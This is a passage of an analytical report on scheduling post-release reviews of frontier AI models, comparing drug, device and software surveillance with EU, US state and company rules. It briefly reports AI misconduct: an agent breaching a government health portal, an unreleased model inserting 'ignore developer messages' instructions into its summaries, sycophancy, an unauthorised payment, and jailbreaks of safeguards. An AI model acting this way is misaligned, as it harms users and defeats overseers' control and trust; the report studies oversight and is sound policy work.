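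Many companies already release models gradually to avoid overloading their servers, and choosing the order at random would add little work. But the delay postpones the benefits for half the users, some of whom will use a rival's model in the meantime. A four-week delay also reveals only effects that appear within four weeks. To measure effects on jobs, a developer could stagger access between employers over many months. Researchers have compared firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the adopters differ in other ways. A random order would remove that problem if enough employers accepted the wait.

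The third requirement is a log of who used which version, when and with which features. Without it, researchers cannot reconstruct what a person was exposed to. Access to the old model also helps, but Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes them away from researchers who need them for continuing or comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again one day. In the shorter term, developers could let approved researchers query a retired model for a few years.

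Keeping logs creates a serious privacy risk. The conversations most useful for studying mental health include people's accounts of suicidal thoughts and delusions, and linking them to medical or employment records would make them even more revealing. Japanese companies lost about 260 million personal records between April and mid-October 2026, according to the Personal Information Protection Commission, so a developer should not assume that it can keep these logs safe.

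For most purposes a developer can keep daily totals for each version and delete the conversation text. But the developer can't reclassify deleted conversations, so when the definition of emotional reliance changes, as OpenAI expects its definitions to, the old and new figures will not be comparable. A developer could solve this by keeping full conversations only from a panel of users who have agreed to it, then scoring the old and new conversations by the same definition.

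Such a panel would be useful but imprecise. If 100,000 people join and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, that is 150 people, with a 95% margin of error of about 16%. The developer could detect a doubling of the rate but not a 10% rise. People in crisis may also be less willing to join, which would make the measured rate too low. The developer has to ask for consent before release, because it can't go back and collect a baseline from people who hadn't agreed to provide one. It also has to say how long it will keep the conversations.

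## What can drug, device and software reviews teach?

Drug regulators have long had to approve products before anyone could measure their rarer effects. Most of the main trials behind US drug approvals involve fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less, according to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety*. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 patients has a side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 330. Rarer side effects will probably appear only in ordinary patients after approval. Makers of medical devices and software have a similar problem, and all three industries have years of experience reviewing products after release.

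### The European timetable for medicines

A company that sells a medicine in the EU has to send regulators periodic safety update reports, which reassess the medicine's benefits and risks using the latest evidence. *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) sets a default interval of six months for the first two years on the market, one year for the next two, and three years after that. This adds up to eight scheduled reports over ten years, four of them in the first two years. Regulators can also demand a report at any time.

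The default reporting interval is now mainly a fallback for older medicines. Newer authorisations specify their own interval, and a binding list overrides both, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) page *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*. EMA updates the list every month. Regulators can also give all medicines with the same active substance the same reporting dates, so that they can assess the evidence together. The intervals may change again, since the European Parliament approved new medicines rules on 25 November 2026, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026).

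### The American review at 18 months

In 2007 the US Congress tried a single fixed review, requiring the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to analyse reports of side effects for each new drug 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. The FDA recounts the rule's history in a guide for its reviewers (FDA, 2024).

Combining time and use was sensible. If doctors reported every case and a given side effect did not appear in 10,000 patients, the upper bound on its rate would fall to about 1 in 3,300, and 18 months would give slower reactions time to appear. But "whichever is later" meant that a drug had to meet both conditions. A drug that reached 10,000 people in its first month would still not be reviewed for another 17 months, and a drug for a rare disease might never qualify.

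The FDA then studied whether the reviews were useful. In *Assessment of the impact of scheduled postmarketing safety summary analyses*, Sekine, Pinnow and colleagues (2016) counted 458 newly approved products, 300 of which had received a scheduled review. For 11 of the 300, the review found a new risk that led to a label change. These reviews were the basis for less than 2% of the 713 safety-related label changes in the study.

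In December 2016 Congress replaced the rule with a requirement to publish best practices for monitoring. FDA's *Drug and Biologics Safety Surveillance Best Practice Statement* says the reviews largely duplicated existing work, used resources inefficiently and left too little flexibility to focus on riskier products. FDA had an interest in reaching that conclusion because it had to do the reviews, but 300 reviews produced only 11 label changes.

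FDA reviewers now generally read new reports every week for a drug's first three years, and periodically analyse all the reports received since approval. After three years, they read weekly only the reports of reactions they have reason to watch closely. Drugs that need a special programme to control a serious risk still have fixed assessment dates. According to the FDA guide, these programmes generally need assessments by 18 months, by three years and in the seventh year.

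The American experience is a good argument against scheduled reviews of records that someone already checks every week, but a weaker one when a company's monitoring is poor. Nobody caught the breach of the Australian Medicare portal by OpenAI's agent when it happened, and OpenAI found it later by searching old records.

### How long drug risks stay hidden

In 2017, Downing and colleagues at Yale published the best-known study of the delay. They followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications. PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* reproduces the results.

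Of the 222 drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one such event. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and only a quarter had an event within 2.5 years. A single review at 18 months would have come well before most of the FDA's actions.

The review could still have found something. The 4.2 years include the time patients took to develop a side effect, the time doctors took to notice it and the time the FDA took to act. An earlier review can shorten the last two.

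A larger study suggests that the delay has become shorter for some drugs. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues) followed 560 drugs approved from 2001 through 2019 and found that 23% had a safety action. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median delay was 3.1 years for those approved before the 2007 law took effect and 1.8 years for those approved afterwards. The law, which also gave the FDA other new powers, may not have caused the difference. Across all the drugs, the time to the first action did not change by a statistically significant amount.

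Drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as other drugs to have a first safety action. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* links this to the difficulty of detecting problems when few patients use a drug. The uncertainty range is wide, from 2.4 to 28 times as long, but rare problems would be expected to take longer to appear among fewer patients.

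Drugs approved on thinner evidence can have safety problems sooner. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 such cancer drugs (69%) had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. That figure is not comparable with Downing's 32% because the study also counted ordinary label warnings.

### Devices: more risk, more reports

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) sorts medical devices into four classes by risk. A wheelchair is in class I, the lowest, and a pacemaker is in class III, the highest. Makers of class I devices update their safety report only when necessary. Makers of devices in the other classes must update theirs at least as often as the regulation specifies, a requirement the European Commission proposed to relax in December 2025.

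| Device class | Update required by the 2017 law | Update under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| IIa | When necessary, and at least every two years | When necessary |
| IIb and III | At least every year | After the first year, then every two years or after a significant change |

Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) gives the proposed intervals. Over ten years, a class III device would need five scheduled reports instead of ten. The Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) aims to reduce the burden of the rules. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The reform could still change as of 21 September 2026, when Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*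 urged more attention to its rules on diagnostic tests.

In each report, the manufacturer has to state how many devices it has sold, estimate how many people use them and, where practicable, say how often they use them. These figures help put complaints in context, since fifty could be alarming for a device with 1,000 users but trivial for one with ten million. For class III devices and implants, an outside certification body also has to review the report.

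The manufacturer can't wait for its next report to disclose a serious incident. From when it learns of the incident, it has at most two days to report a serious public health threat, ten days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 15 days for any other serious incident. It can send an incomplete report first, and it must report even when unsure whether an incident qualifies. The Commission's proposal would extend the 15-day limit to 30 days, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*.

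MDCG's *Guidance on Periodic Safety Update Report (PSUR)* (2022), from a group that represents the EU's member states, adds useful rules for products that change. If a manufacturer significantly changes a device certified under the older law, the device counts as new and its reporting schedule restarts. If one report covers several devices, the riskiest device determines the schedule for all of them. Manufacturers must also keep reporting after sales stop. For an implant with a shelf life of three years and a working life of ten, they must report until 13 years after they make the last one. Developers of open-weight models have a similar problem, because people can keep using a model after its developer stops distributing it.

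### Software's honeymoon

Users report ordinary software bugs fastest just after release, and the rate then falls as developers fix them. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found a different pattern for vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. It examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs, using vulnerabilities disclosed between 1999 and early 2008.

The median time from release to the first publicly reported vulnerability, which the researchers call the honeymoon, was 110 days. In 62% of releases, the honeymoon was longer than the time between the first and second vulnerabilities. If people found flaws at a constant average rate, it would be longer only half the time, and if they found the easiest flaws first, less than half the time. The result therefore suggests that discovery speeds up as attackers learn how a program works.

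Vulnerabilities in old code support this explanation. In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability found in a release also affected an earlier version, so people had missed it for at least one whole version. Vulnerabilities in old code also had shorter honeymoons than those new to the release. However, many of the 700 releases shared code and flaws, so they provide less evidence than 700 independent releases would.

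The honeymoon also depends on whether the count includes vulnerabilities that were already public when a program went on sale. When the researchers included these, the median time to the first exploit fell to 83 days, and the first wait was typically no longer than the second. A developer can catch such flaws by trying every known attack on a new version before release, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra against older jailbreaks.

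Comparing products of different ages can also mislead reviewers. Clark and colleagues cite Microsoft's claim that a new development process had made Windows Vista safer, based on the 66 vulnerabilities people found in Vista's first year, compared with 119 in Windows XP. But XP had been on the market for six years by then, and people had found only 28 vulnerabilities in its first year.

The 110-day figure is probably now too long for important software, because a model can study an unfamiliar program much faster than a person can. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Even if the figure is out of date, a quiet period just after release should remain poor evidence that software is secure.

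### What AI developers can borrow

Frequent early reviews make sense for failures that happen in ordinary use. The default EU timetable for medicines and the FDA's weekly reading both concentrate effort in the first years, and the FDA finds that products on the market longer are generally less likely to produce new safety findings. The software data suggest that developers shouldn't relax their safeguard tests over time, because attackers improve with practice.

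Reviewers should count use as well as time, but the American rule combines them badly by waiting for 18 months or 10,000 users, whichever comes later. A popular chatbot would pass 10,000 users almost immediately, so only the 18-month date would matter. A model in a small preview, like a drug for a rare disease, might never reach 10,000 users.

The third feature worth copying is reporting by people outside the manufacturer. EU medical device law requires member states to encourage patients and clinicians to report suspected serious incidents to the authorities, who must pass the reports on to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer thinks an incident isn't serious, it has to explain why, and the authority can overrule it. Customers who complained about Claude Code in spring 2026 had no comparable way to make Anthropic respond.

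Reports of drug side effects are good for discovering problems but bad for measuring how common they are. The FDA warns that many people don't report side effects, that nobody knows exactly how many people have used a drug, and that news coverage can produce a burst of reports. A sudden rise in complaints about a chatbot may likewise reflect a viral post.

Device law also protects evidence. A manufacturer investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the device in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. An AI developer can meet this standard with little effort by saving the faulty version, its instructions and its logs before patching it.

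### Where the comparison fails

AI models fall out of use too quickly for a review timetable designed for medicines. Many lose most of their users within a year, whereas the median time to a first safety event in Downing's study was 4.2 years. A developer could try to shorten the timetable in proportion. If a medicine sells for 20 years and a model for one, dividing every interval by 20 turns six months into nine days and 4.2 years into 11 weeks.

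This works for failures that depend only on the amount of use. It doesn't work for changes in hiring or mental health, which take just as long to develop no matter how briefly the model is on sale. Reviewers don't work 20 times faster either. METR's team needed 11 weeks to assess one kind of risk at Anthropic.

A drug's active substance stays the same, so ten years of reports all concern the same thing, but a chatbot's developer may change the weights, instructions or tools every few weeks. Under the device rule, a significant change restarts the reporting schedule. If a chatbot changed that much every month and reports were due six months after each restart, no report would ever fall due.

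Unlike drugs, AI models also face deliberate attackers. A side effect that harms one patient in 10,000 doesn't become more common once it is found, but someone who finds a jailbreak can use it repeatedly and share it. Publishing a side effect usually protects people, whereas publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it helps attackers. Software security is a closer comparison, although a programmer can often remove a software flaw completely, while a new filter may still let some versions of a jailbreak through. Attackers may also need little time to learn a new AI model, since Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within three days.

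Finally, AI products can reach millions of people in days. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, so a reviewer who read complaints once a week could have missed the whole episode. New drugs usually spread more slowly because doctors prescribe them one patient at a time, so regulators get some warning before most patients are exposed. An AI developer that wants the same warning has to limit access deliberately.

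## What do current laws and company policies require, and when?

Rules for reviewing frontier models after release are much newer than those for medicines. Most of the AI rules require a developer to act when it learns of an incident, changes its model or finds that its safety argument no longer holds. Few require a review simply because a model has been in use for a while.

### The EU's code of practice

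The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". The duties are broad, so a Code of Practice sets out one detailed way to meet them. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool and say they assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act. Even for a company that signs, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

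The Code's main document is the model report, in which a developer explains why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The developer normally has to give the report to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold, so the developer has to write down some of its own triggers for a review before release. For example, if the developer argues that its model can't complete a certain kind of cyberattack, one condition would be that somebody gets the model to complete one.

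After release, Measure 1.2 of the Code requires continuous assessment, including "lighter-touch" tests at trigger points. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. Developers choose the trigger points themselves and must justify their choice. The Code suggests defining them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power per answer, or affordances (roughly, the tools and permissions a model has). If a light test, an incident or monitoring gives cause for concern, the developer must investigate more thoroughly or repeat the full risk assessment.

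Under Measure 3.5, the developer must monitor the model by gathering information about its abilities, behaviour and effects, including in the developer's own products. The Code's examples of methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. It doesn't set a frequency for this monitoring.

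The same measure requires developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for at most 30 business days, or about six weeks. Evaluators with this access could try new elicitation methods, which METR could not do with Anthropic's unreleased models in 2026. The requirement to give access does not apply if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model.

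Measure 7.6 determines when the developer must update the model report. It has to do so whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its safety justification. The Code gives five examples:

- one of the conditions listed in the model report has occurred;
- the model's abilities, behaviour or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training or new tools;
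- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss;
- better test methods or other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

The developer must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it. If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the developer must complete the assessment and the new report before offering the changed version.

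A developer must also give the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, behaviour and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will go on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. Once the developer has confirmed an update, it has five business days to send it. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it gets an interim report.

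Six months after its release, a model may no longer be among its developer's most capable. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 only 124 days after Claude Opus 4.6.

### Reports after a serious incident

Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for a first incident report according to the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
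- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The 2-, 10- and 15-day limits also appear in the EU's device law. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The developer needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the harm.

The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the developer is doing about it. A root cause analysis can come later, so an unfinished investigation doesn't excuse missing the first deadline. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

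Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that an attacker used its model in a serious cyberattack, and resolves the incident on 10 May. Its first report is due by 6 March. If it uses all the time allowed, it sends updates on 3 April and 1 May and the final report on 9 July, 130 days after it learned of the attack. These reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. The measure doesn't set a deadline for telling the victim, who may need the information most urgently.

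### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and must publish an anonymized summary each year. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It should give the public its first official count of such incidents.

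New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the act, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second condition, a developer could delay the deadline by delaying its own conclusion. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts New York's 72 hours with deadlines that vary by severity in California and the EU, but New York also has a 24-hour limit for imminent danger.

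A 72-hour deadline sounds strict, but few incidents will meet New York's definition. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

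A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal, in which nobody was hurt, would probably not count unless it involved the fourth kind of event.

That fourth category will be the hardest to apply. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model, when summarising its own work, had inserted instructions to ignore developer messages. Fried and Sabin report that the company found 27 such summaries. A regulator might see this as an attempt to subvert the developer's controls, and the developer might reply that the behaviour did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe. Under New York's act, the developer makes that judgement first.

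Both states also require large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, by default every three months. California lets the developer set another reasonable schedule, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, while New York's office has to agree to any other schedule. The most frequent scheduled reports in either state therefore cover use inside the company, even though released models are used in far more varied ways outside it.

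For released models, New York and California rely mainly on a report published at launch. New York requires one before or at the same time as the release of a new or substantially modified model, and California has a similar rule, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Developers in both states must also review their safety frameworks every year. A framework describes how the company manages catastrophic risk, and a developer can review it without retesting any models.

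Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). But a model can be withdrawn before a yearly audit takes place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was available in Anthropic's consumer app for 228 days. If audits are exactly a year apart, there is only a 62% chance that one takes place during a period of that length.

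All three laws share an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, traces to California. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check it. This produces information for future laws without locking in today's methods. It also makes the quality of a review depend largely on what each company has promised to do.

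### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the California and EU rules. The company's older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its approach to the most serious risks, according to OpenAI (2026).

Under the newer document, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the model reports for its most capable models. The document lists nearly the same three exemptions as the EU Code. The Code exempts a model whose abilities, behaviour and affordances "have not changed", while OpenAI exempts one whose capabilities "have not materially changed". The word "materially" gives OpenAI more discretion. Because OpenAI's exemption doesn't mention behaviour or affordances, a model that had become more deceptive but no more capable could qualify if the exemption is read literally. OpenAI says separately that it will update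 a report if its safety justification is materially undermined, which should cover a serious change of that kind. The document is only a public summary of OpenAI's EU framework, so the full version may be stricter.

OpenAI commits less firmly to its light tests than to its six-monthly decision. It says it "may from time to time" run the tests, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risks have changed.

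OpenAI also has targets for disclosing misbehaviour by its own models. According to Fried and Sabin, it aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, go on a slower track with no stated limit. This omission is unfortunate because complex cases are the most likely to have victims. If the days are counted from when staff assign a case to a track, rather than from when an employee flags it, an unassigned case could also wait indefinitely.

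Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models that are publicly available on a chosen coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report's coverage date was the full 30 days before. The reports also cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

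A model released just after a Risk Report's coverage date can wait almost seven months to appear in one. Suppose one report has a coverage date of 1 January and is published on 31 January, and the next is published on 31 July. A model released on 2 January would first appear in a Risk Report 210 days after its release. Anthropic partly addresses this delay with off-cycle analyses. It publishes one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The long wait therefore mainly affects models that Anthropic does not consider significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

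Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a report both covers a model past its threshold for automated research and has significant redactions, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one. The company asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

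Company promises can become legal duties. From January 2027, New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million the first time it fails to follow its own published framework, and up to $3 million each time after that. The fines help hold companies to their schedules, but also give them a reason to promise less. They are also small for companies of this size. The act defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a company's yearly revenue.

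### When the clocks start

The table lists the main duties and what starts each clock.

| Rule | Duty | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, 1.2 | Lighter tests | A trigger point that the developer chose | The developer decides |
| EU Code, 1.3 | Assess the safety framework | Release, or earlier doubts about the framework | 12 months, or sooner if doubts arise |
| EU Code, 7.6 | Update the model report after a change or discovery | Awareness of grounds for an update | A "reasonable" time; before release for a deliberate change |
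| EU Code, 7.6 | Update the reports on the most capable models | The last report to the AI Office | Six months, with three exemptions |
| EU Code, 9.3 | First incident report | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| EU Code, 9.3 | Further incident reports | The first report | Every four weeks |
| EU Code, 9.3 | Final incident report | Resolution of the incident | 60 days |
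| California, SB 53 | Incident report | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Incident report | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| California and New York | Summaries of risks from internal use | The calendar | Three months, or another schedule |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent audit | The calendar, from 2028 | One year |
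| OpenAI | Decide whether to update model reports | The calendar | Six months |
| OpenAI | Disclose misbehaviour by its models | A flagged case; exact start unclear | 6 or 12 business days, with no limit for complex cases |
| Anthropic | Risk Report | The previous Risk Report | 3–6 months |
| Anthropic | Analysis of a much more capable public model | Release | On release |
| Anthropic | Analysis of a riskier internal model | Anthropic's own determination | 30 days |

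All the incident laws count from the moment a developer learns something. The time from a harmful event to the first report is therefore

time to report = detection lag + legal deadline

and the incident deadlines limit only the second part. If a developer takes 60 days to detect an incident, about as long as OpenAI took with some of its 2026 cases, a 15-day deadline brings the report on day 75. A three-day deadline brings it on day 63, which is 16% sooner. Halving the detection lag while keeping the 15-day deadline would bring it on day 45. Lawmakers who want earlier warnings have more to gain from requiring better monitoring than from shortening deadlines that are already short.

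A law can't easily start a reporting deadline at the incident itself, because a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about. But starting the deadline when the company learns of the incident gives it an incentive not to look for one. The EU Code counters this incentive by requiring developers to monitor their models, search outside sources for incidents and keep records before an incident occurs. Its drafters warn that evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of an incident.

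None of these rules schedules a review in the first days or weeks of use. Under the EU Code, the first model report is due at release, so the next fixed date is in effect the six-monthly update. By then, a model with 10 million conversations a day would have had about 1.8 billion, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have happened about 180 times. A model in a small preview would have the same deadline after very little use.

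Measure 1.2 comes closest to a rule on early use, because it lists "user access" among the possible trigger points. A developer could commit to running a set of tests at 10,000 users, at a million and at every tenfold increase after that. The Code also lists expanding access gradually, based on monitoring, as an example of a safety measure. A developer that chose this would have to look at evidence from early users before admitting more. Both ideas are good, but the European Commission presents them as examples, so a developer can meet the Code without using either.

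### A model that hasn't changed but looks more dangerous

A hypothetical case shows how the rules fit together. A company releases a model in the EU on 1 March 2027. In its model report, the company says the cyber risk is acceptable because the model completes 20% of a set of simulated attacks, below the company's limit of 50%. On 1 June, a university publishes a better scaffold that lets the same model complete 55% of the attacks. The company has not changed the model, its instructions or its tools.

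The six-monthly update would be due on 1 September. On a literal reading of the Code, the company can skip it, because the model's abilities haven't changed. It could do the same things in March, although nobody knew how to get it to do them. Yet the published scaffold is also an improvement in test methods, one of the Code's examples of grounds for an update. The result depends on what the company does in the meantime:

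| By 1 September | Can the company skip the six-monthly update? | Must it update the report anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has learned anything new | Yes | No |
| The company has tried the new scaffold and got 55% | Yes, on a literal reading | Yes, within a reasonable time |
| The scaffold is public, but the company hasn't tried it | Yes, on a literal reading | Probably, but it may not realise this |
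| The company is building the scaffold into its own product | Not once the product changes | Yes, before it offers the new version |

The exemption and the trigger don't formally contradict each other. The exemption removes only the six-monthly duty, so a company that has seen the 55% result can't use it to avoid an update. The problem arises in the third row, where a compulsory review in September would have given the company a reason to look for new scaffolds and try them. The exemption removes that reason, and the trigger works only if someone has noticed that the old result may be wrong.

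Other parts of the Code reduce the problem. Monitoring should detect an important new scaffold, and independent evaluators could try it themselves. The Code is also meant to be interpreted with the aim of assessing and mitigating risk, so the AI Office could reasonably treat a newly discovered ability as a changed one. It would help if the Office said so explicitly, because a company that wants to save money will otherwise prefer the literal reading.

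Even when the trigger works, "a reasonable amount of time" could be long. If the company starts a full assessment on 1 June and needs 11 weeks, as METR did for a single kind of risk at Anthropic, it will finish on 17 August. It then has five business days to send the report, so the AI Office might not receive it until 24 August, only a week before the six-monthly date. The company should not wait that long to protect people. If it no longer considers the risk acceptable, or expects that it soon won't, the Code requires it to act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

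OpenAI's exemption for capabilities that haven't materially changed raises the same problem of interpretation, although the company treats its own test results as lower bounds. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every public model whether or not it has changed, so the new result should appear in the next one. But the public might have to wait up to six months for it, because the conditions for an off-cycle analysis concern newly released models and riskier internal ones, and don't clearly include a discovery about a model already on sale. New York requires a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, so it wouldn't require one in this case.

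### Is a six-monthly report risk-based?

Industry groups objected to fixed intervals while the EU was still drafting its Code. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that six-monthly reports are "not risk-based" and would take engineers and researchers away from safety work to produce redundant documents. It proposes that developers update their reports after a major change in a model's risks.

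The final Code already meets part of the paper's objection, which was to a slightly different rule in the second draft. That draft would have required companies to assess every six months whether their safety frameworks were adequate and whether they were following them. The final Code normally requires this assessment every 12 months. Its six-month rule concerns the model report, covers only the most capable models and has the three exemptions.

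Complaints about the workload continued. Twelve digital associations called the third draft's reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final version's simplifications but still wanted much less bureaucracy and clearer testing duties, which it considered extensive but vague. Satisfying all these critics at once would be difficult, because replacing a six-month interval with "when the risks change in a major way" reduces paperwork but makes the duty vaguer.

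The best evidence for the objection comes from Anthropic's experience with its own rule. Its first policy, in 2023, required evaluations every three months. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. According to the changelog of its current policy, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods. This explanation is plausible, since a tight deadline leaves little time to find out why a model failed a test, but Anthropic also has an interest in giving itself more time.

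This experience counts against a full evaluation every three months, but much less against a report every six months, the interval Anthropic chose instead. The FDA's abandoned 18-month drug reviews also support the critics, since they often repeated work reviewers were already doing. The Code is meant to avoid this repetition. Samwald and colleagues note that developers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate, so if little has changed, most of an updated report can refer to the previous one.

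The main reply to the objection is that a developer doesn't always know when a model's risks have changed. In the invented case, the risk assessment became wrong on 1 June without anything happening at the company. A rule based only on known changes in risk works well for changes the developer makes itself, since it can hardly overlook them, but less well for discoveries by outsiders, gradual shifts in use and weaknesses that only attackers know about. A fixed review date ensures that someone looks for these.

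Suppose ten material changes in risk occur over several years, and the developer notices eight of them promptly. Without scheduled reviews, the other two go unnoticed until an incident or a chance discovery. If changes occur at random times, a thorough review every six months finds those two within six months, and after three months on average. The reviews are worthwhile if the harm they prevent in those two cases outweighs the effort spent on all the reviews that find nothing.

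Fixed dates are also easier to enforce. The AI Office can see whether a report arrived by 1 September. To show that a developer should have updated its report in June, the Office would have to establish what the developer knew about the new scaffold and whether a reasonable company would have considered it important. The exemption for unchanged abilities reduces this advantage, because the Office must again rely on the developer's judgement that nothing has changed.

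## What schedule of reviews does the evidence support?

Six months is far too long to leave an obvious fault and too short to measure an effect on hiring. An illustrative calculation shows how poorly any single date fits. Suppose a model has three groups of hidden problems, and evidence of them arrives after 3, 60 and 300 days on average. If the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the share of a group that reviewers can see on day *t* is

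1 − exp(−t/m)

where *m* is the group's average delay.

| Day of review | 3-day average delay | 60-day average delay | 300-day average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 5% | 1% |
| 7 | 90% | 11% | 2% |
| 14 | 99% | 21% | 5% |
| 90 | Nearly all | 78% | 26% |
| 180 | Nearly all | 95% | 45% |
| 365 | Nearly all | Nearly all | 70% |

A single review on day 7 would miss almost nine-tenths of the problems with a 60-day delay. A single review on day 180 would catch most of them, but evidence of the fast problems would go unreviewed for 177 days on average. With reviews on days 3, 14 and 90, that evidence would go unreviewed for only about five days.

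The delays are invented, but the first two resemble some real ones. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within three days, the Medicare breach within 54 days, and the unauthorised wallet payment after 67 to 96 days. The third delay is too short for effects on employment, which researchers first documented almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. If the average delay were 1,000 days, 31% of the evidence would be available for a review after one year and 67% for a review after three years.

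The formula also overstates how well early reviews catch slow problems, because it assumes that some evidence is available immediately. An eight-week experiment can't produce results in its first week. The delay also begins when the problem starts, which may be long after release, as it was with Claude Sonnet 4's first routing bug.

### Ways to choose the moment

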